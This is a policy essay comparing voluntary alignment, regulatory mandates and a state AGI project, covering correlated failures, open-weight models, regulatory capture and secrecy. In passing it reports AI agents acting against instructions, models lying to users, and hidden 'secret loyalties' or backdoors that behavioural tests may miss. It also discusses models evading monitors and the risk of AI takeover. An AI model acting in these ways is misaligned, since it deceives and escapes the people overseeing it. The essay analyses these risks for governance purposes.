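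Even successfully aligning an AI system may reduce risk less than the arithmetic suggests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives the example of a small hacking group whose target runs on unfamiliar software. An aligned AI system explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each kind of help is permissible on its own, but together they make the break-in much more likely.

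### When labs fail together

The figure of 0.59 for voluntary action depends on the labs failing independently, which they probably wouldn't. They train their models in similar ways, so one hidden flaw could affect every lab's models, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable variation. One condition is that developers can't or won't pay the safety tax. Another is a sudden jump in AI capability beyond what the technique can handle. Either could easily affect several labs at once.

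Dung and Mai mainly consider a developer that uses several safeguards on the same AI system. Suppose it has ten safeguards, any one of which would be enough, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

When every lab must succeed, correlation between their failures has the opposite effect and lowers the total risk. If five labs each have a 10% chance of failing and they fail at different times, any one of those failures is enough to ruin the plan. If they always fail together, the total risk is only 10%. Voluntary action would then succeed with probability 0.9, compared with at most 0.88 for the mandate.

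Complete overlap is unrealistic, so suppose half of each lab's 10% risk comes from a flaw all the labs share. Voluntary action then succeeds with probability 0.72, and the mandate's advantage shrinks from 22 percentage points to 9. The advantage disappears when the shared flaw accounts for a little over three-quarters of each lab's risk.

Nobody knows how large the real share is. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents both took real-world actions against instructions in 2026, which suggests that the companies' methods have some weaknesses in common. There is little research on this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of work that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on whether individually safe systems are safe together, a theme that includes correlated failures.

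A mandate can also create overlapping failures if it makes every lab use the same flawed method. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail under different conditions and keeping some in reserve. A law that let labs choose among several methods would make this easier.

### When one success is enough

The discussion so far has assumed that every lab must succeed at alignment. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the worst performer determines the result. Alignment would instead be a best-shot problem, in which the best performer determines the result, if one lab's aligned AI could protect everyone, for example by repairing software flaws before a misaligned model exploited them.

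With the same illustrative numbers, the ranking changes completely:

| Situation | Voluntary | Mandate | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must succeed, independent failures | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| One success is enough, independent failures | Over 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Labs always fail together | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

When one success is enough, voluntary action is best because five labs get five separate attempts. The mandate does worse because an unsound rule would ruin all five attempts at once.

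Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, started a long argument about which of these situations is closer to the truth. One commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. The commenter thinks a bad draw does more harm than a good draw can undo, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one would therefore not help much.

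Even without racing, the total risk grows with the number of frontier models built. If each new model carried an independent 5% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through twenty without one would be about 36%. A single project could still take many of these risks, but it could decide to stop without having to persuade domestic rivals to do the same.

Davidson replied that one responsible lab might make up for the failures of others. It could share a solution to alignment, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to dangerous AI, or show that careful development was commercially viable. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it. In a pure weakest-link world, where any one failure causes disaster, the five projects would be certain to cause it, while the single project would have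 a 40% chance of avoiding it. In a pure best-shot world, where one success is enough, the five would be certain to succeed.

The critic thought a shared alignment solution had a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe if it happened, compared with 30% for experimental evidence and 20% for better practices. But a company might not give a valuable solution to its competitors. The critic also doubted that customers would choose a lab because its models were aligned, since fewer than 500 people might be able to check the argument for their alignment.

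Both sides can cite events since then. In 2025, the critic noted that consumers, including the critic, had switched to capable models that blatantly lied. Davidson's side can cite the decision by two competing labs in 2026 to pause training after AI agents behaved badly. But that evidence came from things going wrong at those labs, and it would be much better if one careful lab could use experiments to persuade the others before anything goes wrong.

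Davidson thinks the good apple wins by a large margin at current capability levels and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. That seems a sensible way to reconcile the two views. It also means a policy that suits today's models could be wrong for the models an endgame plan is mainly about.

### One Western project or several

Davidson and Hadshar use "centralising" to mean that only one project does pretraining. Several labs under strict regulation don't count, even if a regulator must approve each training run. Their critic thinks regulation that strict amounts to centralisation anyway. The distinction affects who holds power, because being able to refuse a training run doesn't give a regulator the models.

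A single project would end the race between Western labs, although teams inside it might still compete. It would also end any competition between the labs to be safer. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could reduce the harmful racing while keeping the competition on safety.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips could give the United States a larger lead, so it could slow down later without falling behind. But China might pool its own resources, try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that racing between the two countries would intensify.

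Some commenters saw the likely bureaucracy as an advantage because it would leave more time for alignment research. Davidson and Hadshar had listed slower progress only as something that might shrink the American lead, and they conceded that this was too narrow. They still didn't favour delay that also made the project less competent.

Security is another weakest-link problem if stealing one lab's model is as useful as stealing another's. One commenter imagined that hackers had a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three labs to attack, they might have to divide their efforts and have only a 33% chance against each, but their chance of at least one success would be

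$$1 - 0.67^3 \approx 0.70.$$

The three labs would be safer than the single project only if each lab's risk fell below about 21%. This comparison depends on attackers being no more determined when there is a single project. Davidson and Hadshar think attackers would be more determined, because the project would show China how much the United States valued AGI. A project might also be larger than the labs it replaced combined. In their example, three labs with 100 employees each become a project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy.

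They add that security only has to be good enough, so it wouldn't matter if a single project were slightly safer. They expect the US government could protect two to five projects at the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and maybe at the fifth. If they are right, security is a reason for the government to help the labs, which it can do without merging them.

Overall, they think centralisation is probably harmful because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain. They think whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They also reject the common claim that centralisation is inevitable. For instance, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and each still cover its training costs.

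Their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they think misalignment is. When they wrote, they put the chance of catastrophe from it below 10%, and acknowledged that many people put it higher. If AI is likely to take control, it matters less which humans were in charge beforehand. They argue that centralisation might not help even then, because it could intensify the race with China and make AI takeover more likely.

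It also matters who is in government. One commenter stopped weighing the advantages of a US project after considering who would run it under Trump. They expected an appointee who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. This is a strong objection to starting a project in 2026, but a weaker one to designing a project for a later administration.

In 2025, one of the two authors still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but that two were better than six. This fits the arithmetic fairly well. If each project has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.53 with six projects and 0.81 with two. A second project still gives the public an alternative if the first goes wrong.

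### An aligned model in the wrong hands

Alignment makes a model more useful to overseers who intend to seize power. The state project's result therefore includes a separate probability, 0.9 in the example, that nobody misuses its models.

Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would make a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the most advanced systems to themselves, since they wouldn't need to sell access to keep up with competitors. The project could also be closer to the government than several labs could be, at least because a president with limited time can work more closely with one project than with several. Once the project was powerful enough, it might also ignore its legal limits.

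They worry especially about secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI system serve its developers or a small group. Such a system might give officials slightly slanted advice for years, or obey a secret instruction at a crucial moment. With several projects, more people outside each one would have the skill and motive to expose this.

But rival labs may lack the access they need to find a backdoor, even if they have the skill and motive. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to find even basic backdoors, and recommends that developers also examine the model's internals at every stage of training. A rival that can only use the model through the public service can't examine its internals. Competition would therefore help mostly through leaks and staff who change jobs, unless the law gave outside evaluators access. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that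 fierce racing could give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of having several labs. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. In a state project, an engineer who objected could only resign or complain. But the department didn't depend on Anthropic, because OpenAI had agreed to put its own models on the classified networks.

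Forethought has also made a case for putting governments in charge. *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if AI improved so quickly that the first project to build AGI could dominate the world. A company's AI would by default be aligned to its chief executive or its governance structure. Even if the chief executive didn't become a dictator, the largest shareholders would hold power. Companies have no experience of governing political power, whereas democracies at least have procedures for it.

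Forethought also thinks a company is the least likely candidate to get that far, because its government already has an army and can take the company over. No one has comparable power to restrain the government. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democracies, in which the others could resist if one member became authoritarian. It holds these views weakly and considers only the world-government scenario, so they don't directly contradict Davidson and Hadshar's verdict.

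The arithmetic left out the chance that someone at a private lab would misuse a model, which biased it against the state project. If that chance were more than about 6%, the mandate would no longer come out ahead of the project.

Misuse and misalignment could also happen together. Anyone planning a coup with AI would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and remove the people who might get in the way. Those people would also be the most likely to notice if the AI had goals of its own. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.9 is correct only if the two dangers are independent, and they may not be.

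### Developers outside the law

No American law or project can directly control what a Chinese lab trains. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a related problem. The best ones are Chinese, though they trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on what researchers measure. The research group Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Britain's AISI gives its own in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate for open models, has published another, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counted the days open models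 took to match earlier frontier scores.

| Estimate | Month in 2026 | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General benchmark scores | 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 days for Amazon's Ergo |

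Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models may widen to as much as nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American labs have become better at preventing distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and several Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to it.

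A gap of three to nine months limits how long American labs can safely wait. Northgate's method takes three months, about as long as Kimi's lag. If every American lab used it and Chinese labs kept their usual pace without it, the best Chinese model would roughly catch up. But Chinese labs might also slow down if they do depend on distillation, because a slower American frontier would give them less to copy.

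A model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given in a test. Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the debate over limiting access to one American company's model no longer mattered.

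These examples involve people misusing AI, and they don't show that an open model is close to escaping human control. METR judged that, as of July, even Anthropic's models were too limited to cause a catastrophe, and open models were months behind them. The danger from outsiders should therefore be fairly small now and grow as outsiders reach capabilities the leading labs already have.

A mandate could cover an American open-weight model such as Ergo while Amazon was training it. Once the weights were public, no regulator could make users keep the safeguards or recall the copies, so any problem would have to be caught before release. For a while, hardware would limit who could run the largest models. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. But in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough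 for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

The few months' lead would be most valuable if one aligned AI could protect everyone, because the leading labs could use the time to strengthen the world's defences. If any one misaligned model could cause disaster, the lead only postpones the problem, and the outsiders have to align their models too. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay therefore thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was stronger than that for merging only American ones. Washington can regulate a race between its own companies but not one with Beijing. Davidson and Hadshar's side of the discussion considered such a merger very unlikely.

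Suppose there is only a 0.5 chance that no outsider causes the disaster. The mandate's chance of success then falls from 0.81 to 0.41. Making the rule certain to be sound would raise that only to 0.45, while an agreement that raised the chance of no outsider causing the disaster to 0.75 would bring it to 0.61. If foreign labs are that dangerous, the United States would gain much more from a workable treaty than from perfecting its own law.

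## Who could capture the regulator or the project

A mandate helps only if its enforcers want labs to align their models, and a state project needs leaders who want its models aligned. A captured public body serves the interests of a company, a faction or an officeholder instead of its stated purpose. Labs could capture their regulator, and so could a president who wanted to reward friends and punish critics. The managers of a state project could leave elected leaders with no independent way to judge the managers' work.

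### Stigler's theory and its critics

In the classic theory of capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because a government can keep new competitors out of their market. The companies gain a lot from this and lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to fight back. American aviation is a common example. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board didn't approve any new major airline in 40 years.

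Later researchers found this theory too narrow, because a company can also gain from a weak rule or from a strict one that nobody enforces. Wei, Ezell and colleagues therefore use a broader definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which counts a regulator as captured when industry influence causes a policy that goes against the public interest. A regulator that makes an honest mistake is not captured, and neither is one that takes a company's good advice. The definition leaves out a president who steers a regulator for his own ends, which is a serious omission when the regulator can block AI models.

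If Calder, the leading lab in the earlier examples, wanted to capture its regulator in the way Stigler described, it would support a demanding rule that smaller labs couldn't afford to follow. That rule would hurt competition but might leave Calder's models well aligned. In the newer kind of capture, Calder would persuade the regulator to accept the three-week version of Northgate's alignment method, and this weak rule would defeat the purpose of the mandate.

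### How companies could steer an AI regulator

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy, but a majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all.

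Only three discussed how companies could use regulation against competitors. One of them thought AI developers weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't successfully commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, relays a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026.

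The interviewees most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influence which risks and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners |
| Academia | 10 | Fund researchers and supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold awkward facts and publicise flattering ones |
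| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for famous executives and engineers |
| Media | 7 | Influence what the press reports |

All of these channels can work without a bribe. Suppose a new agency has to decide whether Northgate's method needs three months. It has few people who can judge, so it borrows two engineers from Calder, who sincerely believe that three weeks is enough. They bring test results from Calder's models, because nobody else has comparable data. The agency's head of testing may want to work at Calder one day and doesn't want to seem unreasonable. The agency approves the three-week version, and everyone involved believes they acted properly.

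*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely in industries where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who regulate such industries know they lack expertise, so they ask the companies. All of this applies to frontier AI.

Jobs are another channel for capture, though the interviewees disagreed about how much they mattered in 2024. Some expected more staff to move between government and industry once there were rules to interpret. One thought this movement could reach the scale of the defence sector, because an agency's reading of a single line of law might decide whether a company survived. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral, then lobbied for a provision that would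 have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act.

Outside experts may have ties to industry too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a paper calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed affiliations with for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

### Sacks's charge against Amodei

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's November plan is the kind of capture Stigler described. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He says it wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

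Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.03% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would protect the start-up, and the smallest company covered would spend 4%.

Amodei gave roughly this answer to the charge in August, when Sacks was making it against Anthropic's earlier proposals. He wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier labs and help smaller competitors. His examples were SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also argued that pacing only the very best models would help challengers catch up.

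Sacks then attacked the thresholds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his October complaint that an Anthropic-written bill treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anthropic's June framework used the same number but also exempted companies below certain levels of revenue and research spending. If the final law keeps a similar financial test, Sacks's objection is much weaker. But exempting small companies also has a drawback, because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen point out, have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of their guardrails.

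Sacks also doubts the evaluators. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his claim that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Shared funders and friendships could make an evaluator more lenient, and a law should require evaluators to disclose them. But in its October review, METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do.

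Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* uses the term in its title for an industry's habit of warning about capture in order to block regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies whose accusations suit their interests. People can share Sacks's distrust of the labs and still want rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

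The industry's past behaviour gives Amodei some support. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, says that in recent decades technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Frontier training is also already so expensive that audits would add little to the barrier to entry. Sacks's charge is most convincing against low thresholds and costly paperwork, and least convincing against the power to block dangerous training runs, since the leading lab would probably be the first to face it.

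### When officeholders do the capturing

An official who can block a model has power over the lab's income. Loesel (2026) warns in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that this power would let an administration demand concessions before approving a release. The administration might start by asking for safeguards against requests for help with hacking. A later one could ask the lab to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy.

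Loesel, of the free-market think tank the James Madison Institute, uses China as his example. In 2022, the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023, it required public generative AI services to register and pass security assessments before launch. Over time, regulators began to withhold approval until models conformed to "core socialist values", which turned registration into licensing. Courts would make this harder in the United States, but they have issued split rulings on the Pentagon's labels for Anthropic, so the protection they offer is uncertain.

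The liberal Center for American Progress has a similar fear. Adam Conner gives the example of Republicans getting a new model before an election while Democrats do not. A few weeks of exclusive access to a much better model might help a campaign study voters, write advertisements and plan its spending. Because the criteria for early access are secret, the Democrats might never learn that they had been excluded.

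Conner gives two more examples. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor his family had invested in. Or officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before letting the company release it. Both cases are hypothetical, but Conner thinks Trump's record makes them easy to imagine. He cites Trump's order against "woke AI" and the administration's attempts to punish its critics.

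This kind of favouritism would also weaken the incentive to align models. If a friendly lab could get a badly aligned model approved while a critical lab waited months with a better one, both would spend more on political connections and less on alignment.

In June, Anthropic proposed limiting the blocking power to the four risks that developers would have to test for. It also wanted protection against political favouritism. A narrow power is harder to abuse, because an official who disliked a model's politics would have to disguise the complaint as a finding about, say, biological weapons. If an outside evaluator had to make that finding, the official would also need the evaluator's help.

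### When a project's managers control the evidence

The people building a model for a state project could mislead the government without breaking the law. The president would have to rely on their test results when deciding whether to continue. They could choose which tests to run, describe serious doubts as technical details, and warn that a delay would let China win, and they might believe everything they said.

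A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with AI companies is like arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military knows far more about the numbers and can always produce new ones. The managers of a state project would have the same advantage.

Contractors would add to the pressure against pausing. If the project hired companies to build its models, as Forethought has proposed, a pause could cost those companies money. Their staff might also be the only people who knew enough to judge whether the pause was necessary. Members of Congress with one of the project's data centres in their district would also have reasons to keep it running.

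When there are several private labs, officials can at least ask one lab's engineers about another's claims. If a state project replaced all of them, outside experts would lose access to the best models, and their knowledge would soon be out of date. The government might then have nobody to ask except the project's staff and former staff.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Good experimental evidence shows what happens when a company chooses and pays the people who check it. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need recertification every two years and can lose their licence for false reports. Even so, many charged less than the measurements would have cost, so some probably never took them.

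Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants for two years. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others, they made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that plants reported paying under the old system.
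3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more. The best half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. The changes made false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest firms. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

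The planned rules for AI evaluators look more like the old Gujarat system:

| | Old system in Gujarat | Trial | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Random assignment | The lab, from a licensed list | The lab, though an agency could assign evaluators at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The lab | The lab |
| Who checks the checker | The regulator, rarely | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | The government, which can revoke a licence | An agency that could rate evaluators |

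Anthropic's suggestion matches one part of the trial, random assignment, but random assignment might achieve little alone. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure each one's effect experimentally. They argue that the parts support each other. Without repeated readings, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. A law that copied the whole package would also charge every lab a fee, pay evaluators from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of the evaluators' tests.

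Repeating the tests would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and a mismatch probably means a mistake or a lie, but competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Paying them to agree might encourage them to predict each other's answers instead of looking for problems the other missed.

Another difficulty is that only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas the trial used 42 audit firms in its first year. A lab could easily get to know all the evaluators, and a random draw would often give it the same one again. Nonprofit evaluators may also care more about keeping access to models than about fees. A legal right of access would remove the resulting pressure to please labs, but a central fund wouldn't.

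Finally, honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the plants, in extreme cases by ordering their closure or cutting off their electricity. METR's reports have no such power behind them. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but the trial is still a strong reason not to assume that licensed, technically qualified evaluators will report honestly when the lab can replace them.

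### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Anthropic wants to model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, automatic software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The FAA had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who acted for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In its preliminary findings, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) identified "inherent conflicts of interest" in this arrangement. Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the plane safer. In 2016,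 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing, but they did not reach the FAA or lead to adequate design changes.

According to Good Morning America, the committee also found that Boeing had avoided classifying MCAS as safety-critical because it wanted to escape closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own experts.

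The final inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's engineering and secrecy and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, accepted that the system could improve but denied that it was broken. If the certification did follow the rules, then a dangerous aircraft could comply with them, which is also worrying.

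METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, since Anthropic doesn't employ them. A closer parallel to Boeing's representatives is the internal team that each company promised under the White House Accord, or the staff Anthropic offered to CAISI during the Fable 5 dispute. But even outside evaluators can lack independence if a lab controls what they report. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. The Boeing case suggests that evaluators should have a duty to take serious concerns straight to the regulator, and that managers at the regulator should have to give written reasons when they overrule their own experts.

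Delegation looks riskier for AI than for aviation. The FAA had decades of experience and detailed technical standards, which an AI regulator wouldn't have. It could also ground the planes after the crashes while Boeing fixed them, but nobody can count on recalling an AI system that has escaped human control. On the other hand, flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, when the FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers. One disaster can't show how often delegation fails, so the Gujarat trial is better evidence about incentives.

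### Where each arrangement is most exposed

| Arrangement | Most exposed to capture by | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary implementation | Companies | They choose the evaluators and control their access |
| Mandate | Companies | The regulator needs their knowledge, staff and data |
| Industry self-regulator | Companies | They fund it and have seats on its board |
| Informal state direction | Officeholders | They can treat each lab differently without published criteria |
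| State project | Its managers and contractors | They produce the evidence, and no rival lab can check it |

Officeholders are also a serious danger to a state project, because they would appoint its leaders and could decide who used its models. They threaten a mandate too if one political appointee can block a release.

Some kinds of capture do more harm than others. If Calder persuades a regulator to accept a weak standard, the country is roughly back to voluntary implementation, with some false confidence added. Northgate can still use the full method. An officeholder who punishes careful labs for political reasons can make things worse than having no regulation. A captured state project is probably the hardest to correct, because no other builder in the country could show that a safer approach was possible.

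Protecting against one kind of capture can make another easier. For example, Anthropic's most restrictive option for limiting an agency would make the agency depend on evaluators the labs hire. A ban on regulators taking jobs at labs would reduce one conflict of interest, but it might discourage scarce experts from joining the regulator.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for people who work on AI. Both would make officials less dependent on a company or a project manager for the facts. They would do much less against a president who understood the facts and ignored them, so a mandate or a project would also need published criteria and quick access to a court.

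## What secrecy and self-supervision do to safety

Published criteria and a quick route to court are of little use if the evidence is classified. A state project would almost certainly be secret, and a regulator that tests models for national security risks would also keep much of its work from the public.

Secrecy can help stop thieves from copying a model's weights and running it without safeguards. It can also help keep a new hacking technique from attackers until somebody fixes the flaw. But the people inside a secret programme have to find nearly all their own mistakes, because outside researchers, journalists, courts and rival labs can't see enough to help.

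Outsiders have been useful so far. Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak in Fable 5, and a judge in California found that the Pentagon had no real basis for fearing sabotage by Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the two companies tested each other's models that summer to look for problems their own tests might have missed. They tested only models that were already public, so neither saw what the other was still developing.

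Suppose a classified project used Northgate's three-month alignment method, and the method had a subtle flaw. If Northgate had published the method, an engineer at Calder might have tried it, got worse results and said so. Inside the project, only staff with security clearances could try it, and many of them would have helped build it or would work for someone who had.

### Secret methods and public rules

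A government can keep a dangerous detail secret and still publish the rule that depends on it. Export controls have long worked this way, with officials publishing limits for computer hardware and encryption. De Mooy wants AI reviews to follow the same practice.

Publishing the encryption limits also let outsiders show that the permitted keys were too weak, which they could not have done if the limits had been secret. In the mid-1990s, American companies could generally export web browsers only with 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French researcher used ordinary workstations to break a message encrypted with such a key in about eight days. The government later relaxed the rules.

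Companies can also exploit a public limit. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed a chip that fell just below the threshold, and officials tightened the rule a year later. De Mooy proposes using a threshold only to decide which models need a closer look, and letting officials update it.

She would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and promptly tell the public if a review led to a restriction. The administration has instead kept its review framework unpublished, and in June it reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed.

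Applied to alignment, the division might look like this:

| Information | Main harm from publishing it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone could run the model without safeguards | Secret |
| Working attacks and unfixed flaws | Attackers could use them | Secret, at least until defenders have fixed the flaw |
| Questions in safety tests | Developers could train models to pass | Open to independent evaluators only |
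| Reports of a model deceiving its overseers | Usually embarrassment | Public, without details that would help a model or an attacker |
| Thresholds, procedures and deadlines | Companies could aim just below a threshold | Public |
| Numbers of reviews, restrictions and incidents | Very little | Public |

Most alignment findings belong near the bottom of this table. Knowing that a model hides its mistakes wouldn't help a terrorist much, but it would give other developers a reason to check their own models for the same fault. Exceptions include detailed accounts of how a model evaded a monitor, which could end up in the training data of later models.

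### The dispute over cryptography research

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, passwords and private messages secure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* publicly described two attacks that researchers had found with its Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

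Later findings were more sensitive. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, and both companies are hurrying to move their own systems to them.

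The National Security Agency had already asked the companies to pause AI cryptography research. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted them to continue only through tightly defined teams that coordinated with it. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had been waiting to proceed since October and that Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

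But Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story, says the two companies "appeared to confirm" they were still running encryption tests. Both reports could be right if small teams kept testing while the wider research stopped. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened, so it is hard for them to judge whether the request was sensible or worked.

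The agency is considering much stricter rules. Reuters' sources said that people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry might need security clearances and the NSA would see significant findings first. The rules would also limit commercial users' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

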